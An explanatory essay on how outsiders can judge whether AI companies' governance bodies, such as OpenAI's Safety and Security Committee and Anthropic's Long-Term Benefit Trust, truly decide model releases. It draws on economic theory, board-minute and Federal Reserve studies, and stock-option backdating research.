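# Inferring from outside whether an AI lab's governance body really decided

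## What outsiders are trying to find out, and why it is hard

Companies that build advanced AI models have set up boards, committees and trusts to oversee their most consequential decisions, above all whether to release a new model. A governance body is a board, board committee or trust with a stated power over a company's decisions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is part of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects part of the company's board. Regulators, journalists, investors and the public rarely see a governance body at work. They have to infer from an announcement, and any other information that reaches them, whether the body made the decision or only formally endorsed it.

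OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) contains a typical announcement of this kind. OpenAI wrote that the SSC had "reviewed the safety and security criteria" used to judge o1 fit for launch, as well as the results of the safety tests. The company had already released a preview version of the model.

That sentence is consistent with three different histories. The committee may have read the results, been free to refuse, and agreed because the results were good enough. Management may have already settled the launch, and the committee may have gone through the file and approved it as it would have approved almost any file. Or the committee may have heard about the criteria and the results when the release was already under way and there was nothing left to approve. OpenAI did not give the date of the review, report a vote, or say what would have happened if the tests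 had gone badly. In the same month, OpenAI announced that Sam Altman, its chief executive, was no longer a member of the committee, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a news report from the following spring. The committee that reviewed o1 may therefore have included the executive responsible for launching it.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have terms for distinguishing these histories. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide, which a charter, a contract or the law can confer, and real authority as effective control over decisions. At every level of a company, those with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the same executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions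 send them.

What separates the two is information. Aghion and Tirole model a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who works for the principal. A board and its management are one of their examples. Several projects are on offer, and at the start neither side can tell them apart. At least one would be very bad for each side, so nobody wants to choose blind. Both sides then spend effort on finding out more. The board learns everything with probability E and management with probability e; otherwise they learn nothing. An informed board picks the project it likes best, whatever management proposes. If only management has the information, it proposes its own favourite and the board accepts, because a proposal from someone with partly similar interests is better than doing nothing and safer than a guess. The board's expected payoff is

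E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of becoming informed

where B is the value to the board of its own favourite project, and α (between 0 and 1) is the share of that value it can expect from management's favourite. The second term is the rubber stamp. Put in some invented figures, say E = 0.2 and e = 0.9. The board then chooses in 20% of cases and management in 72%, while in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to go ahead. The board's formal authority is complete in every one of those cases.

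So a board can sign whatever it receives without being lazy or captured, because signing is sensible when the other side knows far more. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority downwards without changing the charter. One is overload, since a superior with too many matters to decide cannot study each of them. Urgency has the same effect, and so does splitting the power to intervene among several superiors who must all agree. In a footnote, they mention that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A committee of part-time directors with a long technical file to read and a launch date a few days away meets most of these conditions.

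Management may also have a reason to withhold information from the board. In the model, a subordinate gains from briefing the superior only if the superior's preferred project would also serve the subordinate fairly well. When their aims differ enough, the subordinate does better by saying little, because a well-informed superior will overrule him. This is a problem for safety oversight because informants have the most to lose by speaking about the disagreements a committee most needs to hear about.

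Even an ignorant board can refuse to sign until management produces checkable evidence that the proposal is not harmful. The board will not know whether it is approving the best remaining option, but it will have ruled out the worst ones, which is most of what a safety committee is for. A board can therefore exercise real authority by demanding more test data before sign-off, even if its members understand the model much less well than the staff who built it.

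### Why a strong committee can look like a weak one

Counting vetoes is a poor way to tell whether a governance body really decides, mainly because managers anticipate refusals. Suppose a committee would certainly reject a model whose safeguards fall below some standard, and management knows it. A refusal would mean missing the launch date and having to placate partners, so management adds the safeguards before it submits the model, and the committee approves. If the same thing happens with every model, the committee will have refused nothing after five years. A committee that would approve anything will have the same record, even though management submits whatever it likes. Only the second committee is a rubber stamp, meaning that it would have approved regardless of the evidence. The two committees differ in what they would have done with a worse submission, but neither record contains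 one.

Simple agreement between board and management also hides the board's authority. In a special case of the Aghion and Tirole model, only two projects matter, and α is the chance that board and management prefer the same one. The board overrules management only when both are informed and they disagree. This has probability E × e × (1 − α), where E is the chance that the board is informed and e is the chance that management is. Suppose e is again 0.9 for two hypothetical boards. One knows the facts in 80% of cases and shares management's preference 95% of the time, while the other knows the facts in 20% of cases and shares management's preference 80% of the time. Both overrule management in 3.6% of cases, so an outsider counting vetoes could not tell that the first board has four times as much real authority.

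This argument is also convenient for companies, since any firm with a passive committee can claim that its managers anticipate the committee's objections. The claim needs evidence of its own. Managers adjust their plans only if they believe the committee might refuse, and that belief most likely comes from an early refusal or from questions that management could not answer. Real authority should therefore leave some traces, such as a test that staff added because a director asked for it or a date that slipped before the final meeting, even if most of them stay inside the company. A total absence of friction over many hard decisions does count against a committee, though only weakly.

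### The kinds of signal

A diagnostic signal is a public fact that is much more likely if the body has real authority than if it does not. Little of what companies routinely publish meets that standard.

A body's charter, the written rules that give it its powers, establishes only its formal authority. It is more useful for ruling things out, since a body with no right to stop a launch cannot have used formal authority to stop one. Even the charter text may be private. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, has asked the company to release the unanimous written consent in which the nonprofit's board set the scope of the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). A unanimous written consent is a board decision that every director signs without a meeting.

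A company can easily credit a decision to its governance body in an announcement, but "reviewed" and "was briefed on" commit it to much less than "approved" or "rejected" would. Often the company doesn't specify who made the decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, uses "we" throughout. In Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, Altman explains the release date by saying "it took us some extra time" to meet the safety standards. That could mean that a committee insisted on more tests or that engineers were running late.

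Meeting minutes and recorded votes are more direct evidence of how the body decided. A dissenting vote is some evidence of a real decision, because a body that exists for show has little reason to record one. A unanimous vote is harder to interpret, since the directors may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along. Minutes can list the evidence that directors saw and the questions they asked, but the company controls the drafting, and outsiders normally get to read them only through litigation or an investigation.

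Timing can be harder to fake afterward. A committee had little room for a real decision if it met after the company had fixed the launch, or if it received a long file the evening before the meeting. To check this, an outsider needs at least the date of the approval and the date the company committed itself, and announcements seldom include either.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person or firm that something is true. Its value depends on what the signer stands to lose if it is false, which is why testimony under oath carries more weight than a blog post. Zico Kolter, the chair of the SSC, testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays, which OpenAI had not disclosed in its launch announcements. Testimony is still limited, because witnesses answer lawyers' questions, often years later, and lawyers pursue their clients' interests.

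Outsiders can look for a governance body making a sacrifice that a company would not readily make for show, such as holding up a launch it has already advertised. This shows that somebody took the concern seriously, but not who, since a delay on safety grounds may have come from the chief executive. Resigning is also a sacrifice, but people leave for many reasons. Not For Private Gain notes the turnover among OpenAI's safety staff when it questions the company's compliance with its own safety rules. A departure is much stronger evidence about a governance body if the person leaving was a member of it, or reported to it, and publicly explained which decision bypassed them.

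### A worked example with invented numbers

How much should any of this move an outsider's opinion? Bayes' rule gives a way of working it out. Express the chance that a body has real authority as odds, so that 30% becomes 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is under one explanation than under the other:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the signal if authority is real ÷ probability if it is not)

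Every figure in the table is made up for illustration. Each row starts afresh from a 30% chance that the committee has real authority.

| Public fact | Probability if authority is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of real authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The committee reviewed it" | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | about 32% |
| A documented block of a scheduled launch | 15% | 1% | 15 | about 87% |
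| Ten launches without a visible veto | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | about 20% |

The announcement barely matters, because a company with a figurehead committee has nearly as much reason to mention it as a company with a strong one. Repetition adds little. Applying the same likelihood ratio ten times would raise the 30% to about 57%, but only if each announcement were independent evidence, and ten uses of a stock sentence are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

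The documented block is strong evidence even though it is unlikely under either explanation. The 15% is low because managers anticipate objections and companies seldom publish refusals. For the same reasons, the absence of such a document is only weak evidence against a committee, lowering the 30% to about 27%. The 1% is more questionable. A powerless committee might appear to have blocked a launch if, for instance, the company credited it with a delay that the engineers needed anyway. If the chance of this is 5% instead of 1%, the 87% drops to 56%, so the value of the signal depends mostly on how hard it is to fake.

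The calculation for the ten quiet launches assumes that a committee with real authority has a 5% chance of visibly vetoing each launch and that a powerless one never does. (The "never" is a simplification; taken literally, it would make a single veto proof of real authority.) A committee with real authority would then have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of going ten launches without a visible veto. If management anticipates objections so well that the chance of a veto is 1% per launch, the same ten launches lower the 30% probability of real authority only to about 28%. If the chance is 20% per launch, they lower it to about 4%. How much a clean record lowers the probability therefore depends on how well management anticipates the committee's objections, which outsiders mostly cannot observe.

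### Who advises, decides and oversees at three companies

The starting figure can be based on the companies' published rules about who does what. Under the current rules, people inside the company make ordinary release decisions at all three companies below, and any board-level body has a secondary role.

OpenAI's main text is still its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, its published rules for rating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. A staff group, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendations, and the SSC oversees these decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that the SAG's guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions". The framework does not identify the SAG's members. In the restructuring of October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured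 the SSC's power to require safeguards, including halting a release. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not yet written that power into the framework. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers Californian and European legal requirements, does not fill this gap and refers readers to an appendix of the older framework for the details of deployment governance. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), so older charts that show the team are out of date.

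Anthropic is more explicit about the order of events. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets rules for matching safeguards to model capabilities, staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. Ordinarily, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback only after that approval. But both must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead rests to a major degree on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each release, so a launch may have no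 board or trust approval. These rules seem inconsistent with Anthropic's statement, when it introduced the trust, that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI.

Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, has two bodies that are easy to confuse. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the laboratory's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind promises to release a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The framework's section on governance structure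 is a single paragraph that names no body, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the section "thin". The governance function may well be the Launch Review forum, but neither the report nor the framework confirms it.

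## What board minutes and recorded votes have shown researchers

Outsiders rarely see how a board reached a decision, but researchers have been able to do so for state-linked companies in Israel, listed companies in China, and the committee that sets interest rates in the United States. They measured how often certain events occur, which an outsider judging an AI company could otherwise only guess.

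### Eleven Israeli boardrooms

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011; journal version 2013), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained the minutes of eleven Israeli companies. The state owned nine of them outright and about half of the other two. The minutes cover 402 board and committee meetings, from one year per company between 2007 and 2009, and are unusually detailed, including what each participant said. Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 issues by hand, 1,422 of them decisions and the rest updates. She recorded whether the vote followed the chief executive's proposal, whether directors asked for more information, and whether they changed the proposal or developed their own.

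| What happened | Average across companies | Lowest and highest company |
|---|---|---|
| The board voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions | 0% to 7.9% |
| At least one director abstained or voted differently from the rest | 3.3% of decisions | 0% to 18.8% |
| The board had two or more options to choose from | 1.0% of decisions | 0% to 4.6% |
| The board asked for further information or an update | 8.0% of issues | 1.0% to 21.1% |
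| The board slightly modified a proposal | 4.7% of issues | 0% to 10.9% |
| The board took an active part in working out what to do | 3.4% of issues | 0% to 7.7% |

Directors almost never refused the chief executive's proposals. They departed from them in only 1% of decisions on business matters (such as projects and strategy), compared with 4.5% each for finance and personnel. In 99% of decisions they could only accept or reject a single proposal, partly because they preferred it that way. When one board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, its members told the parties to agree on one set first, and made the choice themselves only after months of deadlock.

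A record of votes leaves out much of what these boards did. In 63% of meetings, the board departed from a proposal, asked for more information or took an initiative at least once. Two of the companies, for example, asked their boards to approve costly early-retirement plans. At the first, a director asked about the cost, the chief executive gave a total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the second, the chief executive supplied a detailed breakdown, but the directors also wanted to know which employees would qualify and which professions the company would hire in their place. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting answers. Both plans passed, so a list of votes would show no difference between the two boards.

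A vote can also hide an argument that the board lost. Two boards each thought their chief executive's proposed budget needed substantial cuts. One demanded a new budget. The other approved the original after its chief executive replied that such interference verged on a vote of no confidence.

Some important choices never reached a vote. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive picked the new one and informed the board, which approved only the legal papers, two meetings later. A press release saying that the board had approved the partnership agreement would have been accurate, but outsiders could not have learned from it who chose the partner. This was fairly typical, since two-thirds of business issues came to these boards as updates.

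Public statements could also hide a board's power. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so. At least two of these departures may have looked voluntary even though the board had forced them. In one case, directors told the chief executive several times that they wanted a change, and he found a job elsewhere. The company announced that he had accepted a new position and thanked him for his contribution.

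The minutes leave out what directors and executives said to one another between meetings, and they record a request for information even if management never answered it.

### Recorded dissent in China

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose how their independent directors vote, including the names and opinions of any dissenters. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every case from 2004 to 2012 in which at least one independent director abstained or voted against a proposal. They found 859 such proposals, from an estimated 0.6% of board meetings. Fewer than 6% of independent directors dissented even once, and most of the contested proposals had a lone dissenter.

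Most of the disputes were about matters on which insiders can profit at other shareholders' expense. Investments, mergers and restructuring made up 30% of them, deals with related parties 16%, and accounting and disclosure 14%. Dissent was also more common at companies that were owed more money by related parties, which suggests that directors were reacting to real problems.

Jiang and colleagues studied which directors dissent by comparing those who had voted on the same proposal, so that differences between companies could not distort the result. A director ten years older than a colleague had about 12% lower odds of dissenting. Directors in their first three-year term had about 20% lower odds than those in their second and last term, probably because they still needed management's goodwill to keep the seat. Directors with more press coverage or more seats on other boards dissented more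 often. So did lawyers, who may be more aware of the legal risks. Chief executives and chairmen of other companies dissented least.

The first-term effect disappears in comparisons across different boards. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to managers being less likely to put forward a bad proposal when they face directors who are ready to fight it. If they are right, the result is rare evidence that managers anticipate objections.

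Dissent seldom blocked a proposal (92% of the contested ones passed). Its main effect was to alert outsiders. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, banks lent the company less, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation.

The results for dissenters were mixed. About 10.7% left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of colleagues who had not dissented, and fewer won reappointment (44.6% against 55.6%). Over the next three years, however, they gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than their colleagues did. When the regulator punished a company, dissenters' odds of a personal penalty were also only a little over half those of non-dissenters. By contrast, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese boards, found that vigilant directors lost directorships and had no long-run reward.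 Fear of punishment may be a more dependable motive than hope of advancement. According to *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Chinese directors vote against management more often after the regulator has penalised someone in their network for negligence.

### What rare dissent implies

Suppose again that an outsider gives a committee a 30% chance of having real authority, then watches it approve ten launches in a row. If a board with real authority fails to approve 2.5% of proposals, the Israeli rate, it would approve ten in a row about 78% of the time. If a figurehead board always approves, the ten approvals lower the outsider's estimate only from 30% to about 25%. At the 1% rate for business matters, the estimate falls to 28%.

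These rates may be too low for a board with real authority, because the average could include some boards that are figureheads. At the company where the board disagreed most often (7.9% of decisions), the same calculation gives 16%, which is still a modest change for ten decisions.

The absence of questions and revisions would be more informative. The Israeli boards departed from a proposal, asked for information or took an initiative on 19.2% of all issues. At that rate, ten issues in a row with none of these would occur about 12% of the time. If a figurehead board never did any of them, seeing ten such issues would lower the 30% to about 5%. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the issues as independent when the activity was concentrated in certain subjects, and because figurehead directors can ask questions for form's sake.

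A question is therefore better evidence if something depended on the answer. The second early-retirement board postponed its approval until management replied, which would have been odd if the directors had meant to approve regardless. A proposal that management revised after the board objected is similar evidence, and it is stronger when management lost money or time by making the change. But outsiders need the minutes, or something like them, to see any of this, whereas a veto may show up as a missed launch date.

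A recorded dissent is mainly evidence that one director was willing to object in writing. It is much weaker evidence that the board as a whole could have stopped management, given how many contested proposals passed in China.

### The Federal Reserve before and after 1993

People may behave differently in meetings once they know that outsiders will read the minutes. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private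 with what they said once they knew transcripts would be published.

The transcripts also show how much disagreement a formal vote can leave out. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared members' statements about Greenspan's proposals with their official votes between 1989 and 1997. Official dissent was 7.5%, while spoken disagreement on interest rates was 11.8% among voting members and 19.3% among those without a vote. These spoken figures come from Meade's correction, *Revision to "The FOMC"*, which replaced an original estimate of around 30%. Meade suggests that members voted against the chairman only when the difference was large enough, perhaps because he had to defend the decision before Congress or because many dissents would weaken the institution. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found a wider gap over a longer period.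 Across 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008, 22% of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023, revised December 2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, coded the preferences of everyone at 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. The final decision moved almost one-for-one with the rate change that the chair wanted, and far less with anyone else's preference. Members who dissented had less influence at later meetings, which gave members a good reason not to vote against a decision they disagreed with. Iaryczower and colleagues point out that the chair's proposal generally reflects the majority view in the preceding discussion. The match between the chair's preferences and the final decisions therefore cannot, on its own, show whether the chair dictated the outcome or proposed what the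 others would accept.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 to test whether publication discourages objections. They reasoned that members who care about their reputation have more to lose from dissenting if outsiders can read what they said. Members did voice less dissent from Greenspan's proposals after 1993. In the working-paper version, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported this for both interest rates and the committee's "bias", its signal about future policy.

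Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied the full transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan. They used an algorithm that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about. After 1993 the meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members used more numbers. But the economy also changed over those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build and should react more strongly to publication.

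The newer members reacted differently in the two main parts of the meeting. In the first, members present views of the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. The newer members used more numbers and covered more topics in this part, a sign of better preparation. In the second, members respond to the chairman's policy proposal, with less chance to prepare. The newer members spoke up less often in this part, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, all of which suggests conformity.

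To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues scored how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues discussed later. The newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This is compatible with Meade and Stasavage's finding, since members can prepare better and still object less. But the score measures influence over topics, which is only indirect evidence of influence over interest rates and even less direct evidence of better decisions.

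Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure the quality of decisions directly. They estimated a model in which members have their own leanings and imperfect information, and want to look competent. In the model, publication reduced dissent on average but raised the overall chance that a member would recommend the right policy, mainly because members suppressed their personal biases. Publication improved recommendations in recessions, but secrecy did better in booms. The estimate relies on the simplifying assumption that the right policy is always to tighten in a boom and loosen in a recession. Iaryczower and colleagues give less weight to preparation than Hansen and colleagues do, because committee members have large staffs gathering information for them.

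Publication could also lead members to argue in private before the meeting. A former governor recalled that Greenspan visited the other governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The presidents of the regional banks, who work in other cities, had fewer such conversations. Hansen and colleagues found that their results became stronger when they looked only at these presidents, so private talks probably do not explain the results. Company boards lack this geographical safeguard. Directors who expect outsiders to read their minutes can settle a disagreement by phone and then hold a short, harmonious meeting.

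### How far the findings apply to AI companies

None of these bodies closely resembles a safety committee at an AI company. The Israeli directors were government appointees who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on performance. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect that directors with stronger financial incentives would be more active. The averages also include many routine items, such as 191 approvals of old minutes. Releasing a powerful model is a rarer and more important decision, so directors may well examine it more closely. Audit issues may be the nearest equivalent in the data, since they also involve checking management's work. The boards asked for more information on 26% of them.

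In the Israeli study, the odds of a vote wholly or partly against the chief executive were about four times as high in committee meetings as in full board meetings, which is mildly encouraging for bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But boards asked for less information and took fewer initiatives when outside directors made up a larger share of those present, perhaps because outsiders knew less about the company. The study covered only eleven companies, so either pattern could be peculiar to them. Still, the second pattern is a reason to be cautious about treating formal independence as evidence of real authority.

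The Chinese findings depend heavily on the disclosure rule. A dissenting director there could count on attention from investors and the regulator. As Jiang and colleagues note, American companies do not publicly disclose how directors vote, so a dissenter at an American AI company would risk losing the seat without earning any public credit. Formal dissent may be even rarer there. The Chinese directors were also protecting shareholders, who could respond by selling. The people a safety committee is supposed to protect mostly own no shares and may never hear about the disagreement.

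The Federal Reserve has the best records, but its rate-setting committee has a quite different task from OpenAI's safety committee. It sets interest rates itself, and it returns to much the same question about eight times a year with its own experts to consult. OpenAI's committee oversees release decisions that management makes. The Federal Reserve evidence is therefore more useful for judging how publishing records would affect a board's discussions than for estimating how often a safety committee should overrule management.

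The gap between what people say in a meeting and how they vote is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies. In the Israeli minutes, directors often argued and then voted with the majority, and the Federal Reserve transcripts show the same gap. Meade cites a similar pattern at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes and 9% in official decisions. If the pattern holds in bodies this different, it probably holds at AI companies too.

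## Stock option backdating: false decision dates found from public data

Outsiders usually have to trust the dates on minutes and consents. In the 2000s, researchers found a way to test one kind of date, when a company's board or compensation committee had supposedly granted stock options to executives. Using only share prices and the companies' own filings, they concluded that many of the dates were false.

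### Why the date was worth money

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. American companies usually set it at the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a share closes at $30 on 3 March and at $40 on 28 March, the day a committee approves a million options. The exercise price should then be $40, and the recipients gain only if the share rises above that. If the company instead records the grant date as 3 March, which is called backdating, the exercise price falls to $30 and the recipients are already $10 million ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stock Options*, undisclosed backdating broke securities, accounting and tax rules.

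The company in this example could have openly granted options at $30 on 28 March. But it would have had to record the $10 discount as an expense under the accounting rules of the time, and it might have lost a tax deduction. Shareholders also disliked discounted options. A false date gave executives the discount without any of these drawbacks.

### A pattern in share prices

In *Good Timing*, Yermack (1997) studied 620 option awards to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. Over the 50 trading days after an award, the company's shares beat the market by more than 2% on average. The awards stayed secret for many months, so investors could not have been reacting to them (Yermack 1995, the working-paper version). Yermack's explanation was that chief executives received options shortly before good news.

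In *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, Lie (2004) examined 5,977 awards from 1992 to 2002 and found that share prices fell before the award and rose after it. The pattern was strongest in the 1,668 awards that clearly did not follow an annual schedule. After allowing for market movements, shares lost about 3% in the thirty trading days before these awards, then gained 2% in the next ten days and almost another 2% in the twenty after that. For awards made at about the same time each year, which leave less freedom to choose a date, the fall and the rise were only about 1% each.

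Foresight could explain this, since executives often know about their company's results before investors do. Lie therefore looked separately at the part of each share's movement that came from the market as a whole. For comparison, he drew five random dates for the same company, each one to six months away from the award. Awards tended to come just after market-wide falls and just before market-wide rises. Executives are unlikely to be able to reliably predict the whole market two days ahead, so foresight is a poor explanation for this pattern.

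The simpler explanation was that somebody had picked the date later, after seeing the prices. Lie acknowledged that insiders might have some ability to forecast the market, and warned that a pattern across thousands of awards could not show which companies had falsified their dates.

### The odds for a single company

An outsider who suspects one company can count how often its grants fall on the cheapest day. If a month has 21 trading days, a date picked at random has a 1 in 21 chance of being the one with the lowest price. For six grants with independently picked dates, the chance that all six hit the low is

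(1/21)^6 = 1/85,766,121

or about once in 86 million times. In March 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of this general kind for the chief executive of Comverse Technology, a communications software company. It put the odds that his grants had fallen just ahead of such sharp price gains by chance at one in six billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, cited the figure when it sued three former Comverse executives that August, in the SEC's *Complaint*.

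The 86 million figure is based on the assumptions that every trading day is equally likely to be chosen, that one grant's date doesn't affect the next, and that nobody picked out the company because its record looked odd. Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues, consultants who criticised such calculations, compared the assumption of random dates to a lottery draw. Real boards don't choose dates at random, and a board might honestly prefer to grant options after the share price has dropped.

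These assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose, generously, that an honest policy of granting after price drops gives each grant a 1 in 5 chance of landing on the month's low. The chance of six out of six is 1 in 15,625. If a researcher searches 7,774 companies with six grants each, there is about a 39% chance that at least one honest company will have a perfect record. With the original 1 in 21 chance per grant, that falls to about 1 in 11,000. A striking record is a good reason to ask for the company's emails and drafts, but showing that the grant dates weren't random doesn't prove that any of them were false.

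### What the directors signed

Comverse's option plans gave a compensation committee, usually of three directors, full authority over who received options and on what terms. The committee nearly always acted by unanimous written consent, without a meeting. According to the SEC, the chief executive, later with the chief financial officer's help, reviewed past share prices and chose a day when the price was low. The general counsel or an assistant then drafted a consent form that dated the committee's action "as of" that day.

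The directors usually first learned of a grant when they received the form or a phone call about it. They checked the total number of options and the amounts for senior executives, signed the form without dating it, and returned it. The grant "as of" 18 October 1999 had an exercise price of $93, but the general counsel did not send out the forms until 23 November, when the shares closed at $127.06. Across 3.8 million options, the difference came to about $130 million. The general counsel later pleaded guilty and admitted conspiring with the chief executive to backdate options, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Former Comverse Counsel Settles on Backdating Charges*.

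The committee had formal authority over the date and the price but, on this account, real authority over neither. It did have some influence over the size of awards. The SEC alleged that executives added invented employees to the lists to build a secret reserve of options, and kept these awards small enough to escape the committee's attention. Executives would not have needed to keep the awards small if the directors had checked nothing.

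The SEC alleged that Apple's general counsel had also falsified minutes. Its *Complaint* against two former Apple executives concerned, among other things, a grant of 7.5 million options to Steve Jobs, then chief executive. Jobs and the company agreed the final terms on 18 December 2001, when Apple's shares closed at $21.01. The general counsel allegedly had her staff write minutes recording a vote at a special board meeting on 19 October, when the shares had closed at $18.30. No such meeting took place. She also allegedly removed references to an earlier version of the grant from the minutes of two real meetings, and Apple's auditors received the false records.

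Share prices alone might not have exposed Apple. When the general counsel proposed dates for an earlier grant to six executives, she allegedly passed over the lowest price of January 2001, $14.875, and suggested $16.563 "to avoid claims of inappropriate conduct". Apple chose 17 January, at about $16.81. A test that counts grants made on the month's lowest-priced day would have missed this one, because it works best against people greedy or careless enough to pick that day.

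The directors returned their signed forms for that grant by 7 February. Fortune's *SEC sees Apple backdating as one woman fraud spree* (2007) speculated that some directors may have believed the decision was made on 17 January, while others did not look closely or did not see why the date mattered. An "as of" date can also be innocent. The law firm Simpson Thacher described cases in which a board decides on the stated day but the signatures arrive later.

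Directors can write the date beside their signatures to show whether they signed a written consent later than the date in its text. *Another Options Backdating Criminal Action* (2006), a note for corporate lawyers, recommended this after the Comverse charges. It reported the government's position that a grant made by written consent dates from when the directors sign, even if the text gives an earlier date.

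### What happened when companies had to report within two days

Before August 2002, executives could often wait until after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shortened the deadlines for reports by insiders, and the SEC's new rule (Federal Register, 2002) required executives to report option grants within two business days, starting with those made on 29 August. A company could still write an earlier date on a consent, but the report would then be visibly late because, as Sen pointed out, nobody at the company could backdate the day the SEC received it.

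Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, tested for backdating by comparing abnormal returns (the part that market movements do not explain) under the old and new reporting rules. Among larger companies, the average abnormal gain in the thirty trading days after a grant fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, and the abnormal loss before a grant shrank from 5.6% to 1.0%. If executives had simply been good at anticipating news, a faster reporting deadline should not have made so much difference.

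The scandals might also have made executives more cautious, so Heron and Lie divided the grants made under the new rule by how quickly executives had reported them.

| Trading days from grant to filing | Number of grants | Abnormal return from 30 days before the grant to the grant date | Abnormal return over the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or less | about 670 | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| Two | about 1,860 | −1.2% | +1.9% |
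| Three | about 550 | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| More than three | about 660 | −3.1% | +7.3% |

Neither figure in the first row is statistically distinguishable from zero. General caution after Enron cannot easily explain why the pattern was stronger when companies took longer to file. Companies that file late may differ from others in many ways, but Heron and Lie also found almost no abnormal gain in the three days after a filing. This suggests that most of the gain came between the claimed grant date and the filing, when somebody could still choose the grant date in hindsight.

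In a later study, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was, using 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. With honest dates, a share should do worse in the 20 trading days after a grant than in the 20 days before about half the time. They assumed that this never happens with a manipulated grant. If p is the fraction of manipulated grants and q is the fraction after which the share did worse, then

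q = (1 − p) ÷ 2, so p = 1 − 2q

The stock did worse after about 43% of all grants, which gives an estimate for p of 13.6%. The method cannot separate backdating from other ways of timing a grant, but those probably contributed little, because the estimate was only 0.3% for grants reported within a day, when there was little room for backdating.

Heron and Lie estimated that 23.0% of unscheduled grants at the market price were backdated or otherwise manipulated before the new rule, and 10.0% after it. Under the new rule, the estimate was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late, nearly as high as before the rule. They also estimated that 29.2% of companies had manipulated at least one grant over the whole period.

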